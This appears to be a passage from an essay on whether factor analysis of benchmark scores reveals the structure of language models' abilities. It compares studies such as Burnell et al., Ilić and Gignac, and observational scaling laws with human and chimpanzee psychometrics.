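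Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity, suggested three factors. Burnell and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate and named them with the help of labels that Burnell, a cognitive scientist, had assigned to the tasks.

| Factor | Share of variance | Tasks with high loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | Summarising BBC articles, answering questions about books and film scripts |
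| Language modelling | 31% | Predicting the next piece of text in several collections of English |
| Reasoning | 17% | Mathematics problems, finding patterns in symbols |

The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance in scores, but the statistical model fit poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which compares it with a model in which the tests are unrelated, was 0.70. A perfect fit scores 1, and the conventional minimum is 0.90. Factors can account for most of the variation in scores and still fail to reproduce the correlations between tests, so the 82% does not make up for the poor fit.

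Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and again found three factors with mostly similar loadings. This makes it less likely that the factors are an artifact of one statistical technique, but both analyses used the same 29 models.

The reasoning factor depended heavily on two of the models, OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci-002 and davinci-003, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it. The next best model scored 1.04. By my calculation from the published factor scores, these two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning.

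The factor may therefore reflect whatever set these two models apart, which may not be reasoning alone. Some of the loadings also fit the name badly. Recognising toxic comments loaded at 0.83, while two tests of deductive reasoning loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28.

### An ability to predict text

The language modelling factor has no obvious human counterpart. People anticipate words in conversation, but no broad ability in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory consists of assigning accurate probabilities to the next piece of text. Language models learn to do this in their initial training.

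The factor may reflect a scoring method, because three of its four main tasks use the same measure, bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that follows. The fourth task, BLiMP, uses a different measure, whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and it still loaded at 0.80. This is some evidence against the scoring explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because BLiMP also relies on the probabilities a model gives to text.

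Burnell and colleagues also measured how the factors correlated with instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. The correlation was −0.50 for language modelling and +0.44 for reasoning. They thought this made sense because instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting text and towards doing what the user wants. They concluded that a change that improves one ability might damage another.

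Their data include four sizes of GPT-3, both with this kind of training (the InstructGPT versions) and without it, so we can check whether the trade-off appears in these models. The largest size is davinci-002.

| Version | Language modelling: GPT-3 | Language modelling: InstructGPT | Reasoning: GPT-3 | Reasoning: InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| Babbage | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
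| Curie | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Davinci | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.02 | 3.11 |

After the training, the three smaller models were worse at language modelling but hardly better at reasoning, while the largest was much better at reasoning and no worse at language modelling, so no model size shows the trade-off between the two. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest models may have been too small to fine-tune without disrupting what they had learned. The InstructGPT models had also received training based on human ratings of their answers, so instruction tuning may not have caused all of the differences.

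The table supports treating language modelling and reasoning as separate, since each changed without the other. It is weaker evidence that either is a single ability, because a factor score combines several tests and does not show whether results on those tests all changed together.

### "Claudiness" and a single factor

Later studies found different structures. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to results the organisation had collected. The largest component, which Burnham called "General Capability", accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks that contributed most to it.

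The next component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on benchmarks where models do office work, operate a computer or play the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on benchmarks of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Burnham first described it as roughly "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the name "Claudiness".

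Claudiness is a weak explanation because, as a component, it only summarises the scores, not because it is a construct no psychologist would have proposed. Burnham's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, where a model works through programming tasks by itself, and that its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics because it did not invest similarly there. If so, Anthropic's priorities explain the pattern, and Claudiness is a name for their effect.

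Burnham used the pattern to compare two accounts of general capability. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent account, because it suggests that progress in one area does not automatically carry over to others. The analysis also estimated missing scores from the results of similar models, which might have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

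Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even simpler structure in an exploratory factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Differences in model size may explain part of such a factor, but how much they explain is a separate question.

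### Why the number of factors changes

A factor can only represent a difference between the models in the table. The ADeLe Team, who developed a system for rating the abilities that tasks require, point out that an ability explains none of the variance between models of a generation if most of them have it or most of them lack it, so factor analysis will miss it. Finding three factors in 2023 and one in 2026 therefore doesn't show that language models went from having three abilities to having one.

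Suppose we keep the same tests from the four-test example but choose AI models whose mathematical abilities are half as spread out. The correlation between algebra and geometry falls from 0.72 to 0.40, because error now accounts for more of the differences in scores. If all the models were equally good at mathematics, the correlation would be zero and the mathematics factor would disappear, even if every model could solve every problem.

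Including a wide range of models raises the correlations between scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher on benchmarks with few results spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5 would make nearly all abilities seem correlated, while comparing models released in the same month might show that some are not. This is a serious difficulty for AI because developers keep replacing old models with new ones, whereas the structure of human abilities is, according to the ADeLe Team, fairly stable over time.

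Adding people to the population could change the structure again. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places both humans and AI models on Epoch AI's scale and extends it from one dimension to four, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for humans but hard for models.

The choice of tests matters just as much. Haznitrama and colleagues could not have found a language modelling factor like Burnell's, because none of their ten benchmarks measured how well models predict ordinary text. Burnell and colleagues could not have found Claudiness, because HELM did not include tasks that involve operating a computer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Because these correlations are so close, a small selection of benchmarks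 may easily fail to reveal more than one factor.

Haznitrama and colleagues' new tests illustrate this. They gave ten models Raven's matrices, puzzles that require completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. Adding more tests of this kind to the factor analysis might have produced a second factor. But the evidence is thin, because only six models had scores on ARC-AGI 2, and with ten models a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7.

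One factor can account for most of the differences between models even if every model does brilliantly at some tasks and badly at others, provided they are all uneven in the same way. If all of them were excellent at algebra and terrible at reading maps, neither fact would show up as a factor. The ADeLe Team think it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three capabilities when they are so uneven, but the inconsistency arises only if we treat the number of factors as the number of abilities.

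This also limits what we can learn from factor analysis about whether models resemble humans. If a human ability does not appear as a factor in models, the models may all have it, they may all lack it, or the tests may not have measured it.

### Differences between models and processes within one

Even if a future study avoided all these problems and found a reasoning factor in a large and varied set of models, it would not follow that reasoning is a process inside any of them. Borsboom and colleagues made this objection about people, using the example of Einstein taking an intelligence test. Asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is a concept for explaining why Einstein does better than other people, and is not one of the steps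 he goes through.

Borsboom and colleagues think that saying Einstein would have scored lower had he been less intelligent only restates the comparison with other people. The data show that people with lower intelligence get lower scores, but not what would happen if someone lowered Einstein's intelligence. Two people may also reach the same score by different processes, or fail the same question for different reasons.

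The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued more generally that results about differences between individuals apply to changes within one individual only under strict conditions, which he borrowed from the theory of ergodic processes in physics and mathematics. Roughly, one individual observed over a long time must show the same statistical pattern as many individuals observed once. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology* reports that Molenaar considered these conditions extremely unlikely to hold in psychology, and quotes his 2004 conclusion: "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual".

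Molenaar and colleagues simulated a population in which one individual's behaviour followed a one-factor structure, another's a two-factor structure, and so on. When they analysed the whole population at a single time, a statistical model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even if most of the individuals had a different structure. A good fit can therefore be misleading, and 156 language models whose scores fit a single general factor could likewise have very different internal structures.

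Borsboom and colleagues held that differences in a latent variable could cause differences in scores between people without the variable causing anything within a person. The philosopher Weinberger replied that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals, according to Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015). Borsboom acknowledged that Weinberger had clearly spelled out the strong assumptions behind such models. If Weinberger is right, showing that the factors in language models are causes requires evidence from inside single models, or at least from changing them.

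Differences in height have the same effect within one person as between people. For example, someone wearing platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. To test whether psychological constructs work the same way, Borsboom and colleagues suggest measuring the same person many times and checking whether the factors match those found between people. Researchers could similarly test versions of one language model saved at different points in its training. But most abilities improve during training, so the scores might rise together even if the abilities were unrelated.

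Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, if each attempt is a separate conversation. Researchers can therefore estimate how likely it is to answer each question correctly. They could then check whether two models with the same factor levels have the same chance of answering each question correctly. If the models' chances differ, the same level means different things in the two models.

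The most direct test is to change the ability in one model. In the four-test example, raising a model's mathematics by one standard deviation, but not its comprehension, should raise its algebra score by 0.9 and its geometry score by 0.8 without affecting reading or summarising. If every attempt improved either algebra or geometry but never both, mathematics would still be useful for comparing models, but it would not explain well what any one of them does. The same test would work for language modelling or any other factor that people do not have.

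## Testing whether model abilities are organised like human abilities

Researchers can use confirmatory factor analysis to test whether models' abilities are organised like human ones. They take a list of abilities from human psychology, assign tests to each, and check whether the models' scores correlate as the human structure predicts. A poor fit would count against the hypothesis that models share that structure.

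### What a human structure predicts

Suppose a theory proposes four abilities, each measured by three tests that load only on that ability. If the theory follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll, the four abilities also load on a general factor.

If every test loads 0.9 on its ability, two tests of fluid reasoning should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A test of fluid reasoning and a test of reading are connected only through the general factor. If both abilities load 0.8 on that factor, the two tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

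The hypothesis can fail because no choice of loadings reproduces the correlations well, or because the best solution is impossible. If an ability has a variance of 1, the general factor explains a part equal to the square of the ability's loading. A loading of 0.8 therefore leaves a remainder of 0.36. If the abilities correlate so strongly that the loading has to be 1.05, the remainder is about −0.10, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

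Either kind of failure could mean that the models lack the human structure or that the researchers assigned a test to the wrong ability, and the failure alone does not show which.

### Twelve tests and four human abilities

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, ran this kind of test on models' scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They began with 3,862 models, but many were nearly copies of each other, so they kept 591. Two larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

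| Human ability | Tests assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues); GSM8K (arithmetic word problems); elementary mathematics questions that call for reasoning |
| Quantitative knowledge | Algebra, statistics and econometrics; elementary mathematics; elementary and high school mathematics |
| Reading and writing | European history and US history, both with passages to read; Winogrande (working out which thing a sentence refers to) |
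| Domain-specific knowledge | Law, ethics and philosophy; health and medicine; a mixture including marketing and computer security |

The four-way split failed in the second way, because two of the four abilities had negative remainders. The published correlations also show that the fluid reasoning tests did not form a distinct group. They correlated at 0.55 on average with one another, but at 0.74 with the knowledge tests. HellaSwag, one of these tests, correlated at only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics questions, which were meant to measure the same ability, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which was meant to measure reading.

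This is poor evidence that models have no separate fluid reasoning ability. One HellaSwag question describes a dog running around to avoid a bath and offers four continuations. Anyone who knows about dogs and baths can pick the right one without solving an unfamiliar problem. Ilić and Gignac themselves rated their measures of fluid reasoning as acceptable at best, because two were mathematical and none used the shape puzzles psychologists prefer.

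They then looked for a structure that did fit. One-factor and two-factor solutions scored 0.814 and 0.870 on the Tucker-Lewis index, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. Both scores were below the usual minimum of 0.95. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads directly on a general factor and some tests also load on a second, uncorrelated factor. The second factor combined domain-specific knowledge with reading and writing. The model also allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate in ways that neither factor explained.

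| Measure | Result | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | 0.984 | at least 0.95 |
| Tucker-Lewis index | 0.977 | at least 0.95 |
| Standardised root mean square residual | 0.025 | at most 0.08 |
| Root mean square error of approximation | 0.089 | at most 0.08 |

Ilić and Gignac accepted the one miss because simulations suggest that the last measure can be too strict in such cases. The general factor, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96, accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores and about 94% of the variance in a total score across the tests. The second factor was weaker, with an average loading of 0.50.

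The good fit is weaker evidence for the bifactor model than it looks, because Ilić and Gignac designed the model after seeing other structures fail and added one of the three pairs based on the software's output. Unlike the four-way split, the bifactor model was not predicted in advance, so it still needs to be tested on new AI models. The larger samples can't provide that test because they include the same 591 AI models.

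The merged factor may resemble something found in people. In a study of 6,701 schoolchildren, reading and writing correlated with domain-specific knowledge at 0.91 after the researchers adjusted for measurement error. The two might therefore be hard to separate in a confirmatory analysis of children as well.

Models are more likely to differ from people in the strength of the general factor. Models' scores on any two tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tests, because human batteries include spatial puzzles and the models' tests were entirely verbal. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard family of human intelligence tests, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Longer tests also measure more reliably, which raises correlations, but the average was still 0.63 among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest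 tests.

They called the factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it was intelligence or achievement. Gignac and a colleague, Szodorai, had argued that intelligence requires solving new problems, whereas models train on so much text that they may mostly be showing what they have learned. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Detterman raised a similar objection and proposed giving computers a new set of intelligence tests, with programmers barred from adding data or algorithms afterwards. More factor analysis of the same benchmarks could not settle this, because achievement can produce a general factor too, as when students who have studied more tend to do better in many subjects at once.

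### Two abilities that are almost one

Test designers also create categories that aren't based on any theory of human abilities. MMLU's designers divided its subjects into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and everything else. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) tests whether the two groups of subjects measure the same ability. It analyses how 1,000 open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered all 14,042 questions.

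Their starting point was a formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. In the two-dimensional version, each model has one *θ* for STEM and another for the remaining subjects, and the designers' label for each question determines which *θ* applies. As in a confirmatory factor analysis, this assignment is not adjusted to fit the data.

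The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A simpler check, comparing equally long sets of questions for each ability and correcting for measurement error, gave 0.977. Paquin and Jain then hid 5% of the answers and predicted them. Assuming two abilities rather than one improved the predictions by 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability), or 8.2 times the standard error.

That is strong evidence of a difference, but a very small one. There were about 704,000 hidden answers, so the improvement is only 0.00035 nats per answer. If a statistical model with one ability gave an answer a probability of 70%, a model with two would typically give it about 70.02%. With enough data, researchers can be almost certain that two abilities are distinct even when separating them barely improves prediction.

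The distinction between the two abilities matters more for a few models. For 83.5% of models, the two were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM. Paquin and Jain found that models with a large advantage in STEM tended to be tuned for reasoning. A population with more such models might well show a lower correlation between the two abilities.

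Even if assuming two abilities clearly improved predictions, this would not show that the designers had divided the subjects correctly. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 11 were not in the top 50 for STEM, which Paquin and Jain present as a drawback of relying on the overall score. But when they replaced the STEM subjects with random groups of 19 subjects, about as many models fell outside the top 50. They did not try random groups in the two-ability model, so we do not know how much an arbitrary division of the subjects would have improved predictions.

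They also interpret the division as one between reasoning and retrieving facts, which goes further than their evidence. As they acknowledge, College Biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while Formal Logic is in the non-STEM group. Their analysis of the wording does suggest that different things make questions hard in the two groups. Questions with a higher density of named entities tended to be harder in STEM but not elsewhere. This was the only one of nine such contrasts to pass their strictest test. It is also a finding about the questions, so it can't show that models use different abilities to answer them.

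Test designers need categories that cover a syllabus and make results easy to report, but these categories may not correspond to distinct abilities. Before treating a STEM score as evidence of reasoning, we would want to know that it predicts performance on other reasoning tasks better than the overall score does.

### Children and chimpanzees

Animal psychologists have longer experience of giving the same tests to different kinds of minds. For *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hernandez-Lloreda and colleagues (2010) gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children 15 tasks about the physical or social world. Both species had a similar factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, whereas the children had separate factors for physical and social problems.

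The same tasks therefore did not guarantee the same structure. Children had nothing that matched the chimpanzees' second factor, but Herrmann and colleagues did not dismiss it for that reason. They took the difference as support for the idea that humans and other apes share many skills for dealing with the physical world, but that humans have evolved special social ones.

Later work shows that such comparisons can be unreliable. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, applied Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to another 86 chimpanzees, who had done 13 similar tasks. A structure with four abilities from the theory fitted well, but so did one based on children's results. When the same chimpanzees took the tests again about two years later, the reasoning factors did not reappear. The human structure also failed to replicate in Herrmann's chimpanzees,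 for whom most of the analyses produced no solution.

Noisy measurement may be the cause. Chimpanzees' scores on a task in the first session typically correlated at only 0.24 with their scores in the second. Benchmarks with hundreds of questions are far more reliable, but the models tested on them can be closely related. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so they were much less independent of one another than 1,000 people would be.

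The labels raise another problem. Kaufman and colleagues matched three of the chimpanzees' communication tasks to crystallised knowledge because the human ability also includes communication, though in people it usually involves language and what they have learned from their culture. The more freely researchers can broaden a human category, the weaker a good fit is as evidence of resemblance. Calling HellaSwag a test of fluid reasoning raises the same problem.

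The categories used to describe human abilities can also fit humans poorly. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* tested 185 preschoolers and 55 chimpanzees on three tasks for each of three functions, which were updating working memory, inhibiting a response and shifting attention. In both species, correlations between tasks were low to moderate, and some tasks meant to measure different functions also correlated. If similar tasks failed to separate these functions in language models, that alone would not show that the models are unlike people, because the tasks did not separate them neatly in young children either.

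Animal researchers also study how abilities help the species that has them. Kaufman and colleagues describe studies of birds that relate problem-solving to mating success, and performance on cognitive tests to song learning. How well a bird learns songs can matter to its life whether or not humans have a similar ability. Researchers could similarly relate a language model's abilities, such as predicting text, to outcomes that matter for models, such as how well they learn from further training.

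### Human abilities as a standard to reach

People also use lists of human abilities to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to make this precise because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and because the theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis. The theory has also shaped most major intelligence tests.

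One definition of AGI divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Results for two models illustrate the method, though newer models have since far surpassed both.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
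| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The strongest reason for testing models against a list of human abilities is that it makes researchers look for abilities that popular benchmarks miss. No mathematics benchmark would have revealed that GPT-5 could not remember yesterday's conversation. A list based on factors in models' scores could have missed this too, because an ability that every model lacks does not produce a factor.

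This use does not depend on whether models' abilities are organised like human ones. A driving test covers parking and signalling because drivers need both, whether or not people who park well also signal well. Similarly, GPT-5's total would be 57 whether or not the ten abilities were correlated across models. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-way split is therefore not an objection to the definition.

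Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights to prioritise breadth, and did not derive them from human data either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people should still disclose how they adapted and weighted the tests for AI, even though the theory originated independently.

The definition becomes more debatable where Hendrycks and colleagues use the scores to describe what is inside a system. They say they are testing whether AI has the same underlying narrow abilities as humans, and that current systems have deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery". This assumes that a test which isolates an ability in people also isolates it in a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received full marks for working memory with text. But a person who hears a list of digits has to hold it in mind, while a language model can refer back to the digits in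 its prompt. The score is therefore a fair record of what the models can do, but weaker evidence that they have anything like human working memory.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish "human-level" performance, which is doing as well as people, from "human-like" performance, which includes making similar errors and being uncertain about similar things. A system that solved mathematical problems as well as people, but by methods no person uses, would be human-level without being human-like.

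Researchers even disagree about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues use it to mean a level of ability across many areas. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists find a general factor among people at all levels of ability, and prefer to use the term for the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. By that definition, a population of weak models could show general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that the debate about AGI has largely left out research on human intelligence tests, which already had a definition.

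### When the standard becomes a description

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people a severe weakness in one area typically impairs functioning in general, and it extends this principle to artificial systems. Requiring AGI to have no severe weaknesses is a choice of definition, but whether a weakness in one area impairs a model elsewhere is an empirical question. GPT-5's results suggest that human experience is a poor guide to the answer. A person who could store no new long-term memories would never learn calculus, yet GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage and full marks for mathematics, because it had learned its mathematics during training.

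Google DeepMind's framework is more careful about this. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

- eight basic ones, namely perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition

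The proposed framework would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's profile would show the percentage of these adults it outperforms on each faculty. The framework covers what a system can do but leaves open how it does it.

The researchers include Burnell, who also led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models. They expect the list to need revision because they think some aspects of human cognition may not matter for AI, and that AI will develop abilities that do not fit it. They included "text perception" as an ability without a direct human equivalent, because language models receive text directly, while people take it in through their eyes or fingers.

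This framework and Hendrycks's both draw on human psychology, but they divide memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten categories (working memory, storage and retrieval). Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty, because the division into short-term and long-term memory reflects mechanisms in the human brain that AI may not share. A system with poor memory could have three weaknesses in Hendrycks's profile but one in Burnell's, so the number of weaknesses depends partly on how the designers divided abilities.

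In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) use human abilities as a source of hypotheses. Their taxonomy has 14 domains and 91 narrower skills in three layers. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom, domains such as language and reasoning are in the middle, and planning, creativity and moral reasoning are among those at the top. They placed the domains partly by how early the abilities develop in people and partly by which seem to support others. They state that the taxonomy does not describe the architecture of language models and that they have not validated the proposed dependencies.

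It has already been useful as a checklist. Fang and colleagues used AI models to classify 15,934 papers about language models and found that 21.3% directly studied reasoning, but only 0.7% studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

The layers are harder to defend as a description. Fang and colleagues themselves discuss "ability inversion", in which models do well on advanced tasks but are unreliable at elementary ones such as counting. If advanced abilities in models depended on basic ones as they do in people, such inversions should be uncommon. They might still be compatible with some of the proposed dependencies, so researchers would have to test each one separately.

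Fang and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning builds on theory of mind, because judging an action often requires knowing what the person intended. Researchers could train a model to infer intentions better and see whether its moral judgements improved only in cases where intentions matter. If its judgements didn't change, that would be evidence against the idea that moral reasoning depends on theory of mind in that model. Both abilities would still be worth testing in a model that gives people advice.

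## The general factor and the size of models

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, so a single general factor predicts more about language models than any other construct taken from their scores. Ilić and Gignac called the factor they found "artificial general ability". But scores can also rise and fall together for reasons that don't involve a general ability.

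### Why all the scores might correlate

There are at least four explanations:

- Every test draws on one shared ability, as Spearman believed about g.
- Something outside the abilities, such as the amount of training, improves many separate abilities at once.
- The abilities are separate but strengthen each other as they develop, which psychologists call mutualism.
- Each test draws on many small skills, and different tests draw on some of the same ones.

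Children illustrate the second explanation. In a group aged five to fifteen, the older children would be better at spelling, long division and throwing a ball, and a factor analysis of their scores would show a strong general factor. Most of it would reflect age, which is why psychologists compare children with others of the same age. Children can also illustrate mutualism. A child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a textbook, and knowing mathematics later makes it easier to read about science, so two abilities that were unrelated at first would end up correlated.

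More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a longer training run might strengthen thousands of small skills, and benchmarks might also overlap in the skills they need. But the explanations imply different results when somebody improves a single model. Improving one shared ability should raise every score, whereas improving one small skill should raise scores only on the tests that use it.

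### A general factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can produce a general factor simply by drawing on overlapping sets of skills. Suppose there are *N* skills, all unrelated to one another and each with a variance of 1, and each test draws on a random half of them. A test-taker's score is the sum of their levels on those skills.

The variance of each test is then *N*/2, because it adds up *N*/2 unrelated skills. Any given skill has a one in four chance of being in both of two tests, so the tests share *N*/4 skills on average. Only the shared skills make the two scores vary together, which gives a covariance of *N*/4. The expected correlation is therefore

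(*N*/4) / (*N*/2) = 0.5

With 1,000 skills, two tests would usually share between 234 and 266 of them, and nearly all the correlations would fall between 0.47 and 0.53. All the tests would correlate with one another, even though the example includes no general ability.

Factor analysis would not reveal this. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the skills and another a fraction *q*, their expected correlation is √(*pq*). A single general factor with loadings of √*p* and √*q* would produce the same correlation. In Thomson's example, each test would load about 0.71 on a factor that represents only the sum of a test-taker's skills.

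That factor would still be useful for prediction. A new test that used a random half of the same skills would correlate with it at about 0.71. But the factor would be misleading as an explanation, because the only way to raise it would be to raise the separate skills.

Benchmarks plausibly overlap in this way, since questions about law and chemistry both require a model to read English, follow an answer format and rule out bad options. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. If Thomson's explanation fully accounted for that correlation and the skills were independent, a typical benchmark would have to use nearly three quarters of the available skills, which seems a lot for tests as different as competition mathematics and identifying where a photograph was taken. But the skills of language models are probably not independent, because more training improves many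 of them, so less overlap would be needed to produce the same correlation.

### Predicting from extracted capabilities

The amount of training is the obvious external cause to consider, because researchers have known for years that it predicts performance. A scaling law is a formula for this relationship. In its usual form it relates a model's error *E* to its training compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (FLOPs, short for floating-point operations):

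log *E* ≈ *β* log *C* + *α*

If *β* were −0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the error by about 11%. Both *β* and *α* differ between model families, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, because developers use different data and methods. Most families have only three to five sizes, which is very little data for fitting a curve.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to combine families. They assumed that all models share a few capabilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. Their approach, which is the origin of predicting new results from capabilities extracted in this way, has three formulas:

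1. *B* ≈ *γ* · *S*
2. *S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*
3. log(*E* / (1 − *E*)) ≈ *β* · *S* + *α*

Here *S* is a list of one model's capability levels. The first formula treats the model's error *B* on a familiar benchmark as a weighted sum of those levels, with a separate set of weights *γ* for each benchmark. In the second, each model family has its own *θ* and *ν*, and *θ* is how much each capability rises for a given increase in log compute. The third predicts the model's error *E* on a new task with an S-shaped curve, which keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%.

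Ruan and colleagues estimated *S* by applying principal component analysis to benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families, none of them instruction-tuned. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variance.

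The method predicted well. In the main experiments, the team fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, then predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. Some of the tasks had a reputation for "emergence", meaning that small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. With many models on one curve, the jumps were steep but smooth, and the components predicted them much more accurately than training compute did. The team also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. In a separate test on agents, the team predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, even though OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute.

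We can't tell what the first component represents from the success at predicting GPT-4. Within a family of models, it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with *R*² above 0.9 (1 would mean that compute accounts for all the differences). So among the three Llama-2 models, a general ability is hard to distinguish from the amount of training. The two are easier to distinguish across families, because models trained with equal compute differ in capability. Whatever the component represents, it reflects both how much compute a developer used and how well they used it.

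Ruan and colleagues used this to convert capabilities into the compute that a Llama-2 model would have needed to reach them. Suppose Llama-2 models reach a capability of 4 with 10²³ operations and 5 with 10²⁴. A model from a more efficient family that reaches 5 with only 10²³ operations would count as having 10²⁴ "Llama-2-equivalent" operations. This unit is convenient for forecasting, but it derives scale from benchmark scores.

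### Putting size into the factor model

Kearns suspected that both factor analysis and observational scaling laws wrongly treat model size as a capability. Factor analysis does not account for size, so its strongest factor may represent size. The principal components used in observational scaling laws have the same problem and also include errors specific to each benchmark.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, is a factor model in which size comes before the capabilities:

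*f* = *w* log *n* + *ε*

*B′* = *Lf* + *e*

The number of parameters *n* partly determines an AI model's capabilities *f*, and *w* gives the strength of this effect, which differs between capabilities. The term *ε* allows two AI models of the same size to have different capabilities. The second formula is the ordinary factor model, with *B′* as the test scores.

The scores *B′* are not the raw percentages. Kearns transformed them to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between size and performance. Leaving out two constants, the transformed score is

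log[(*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*)]

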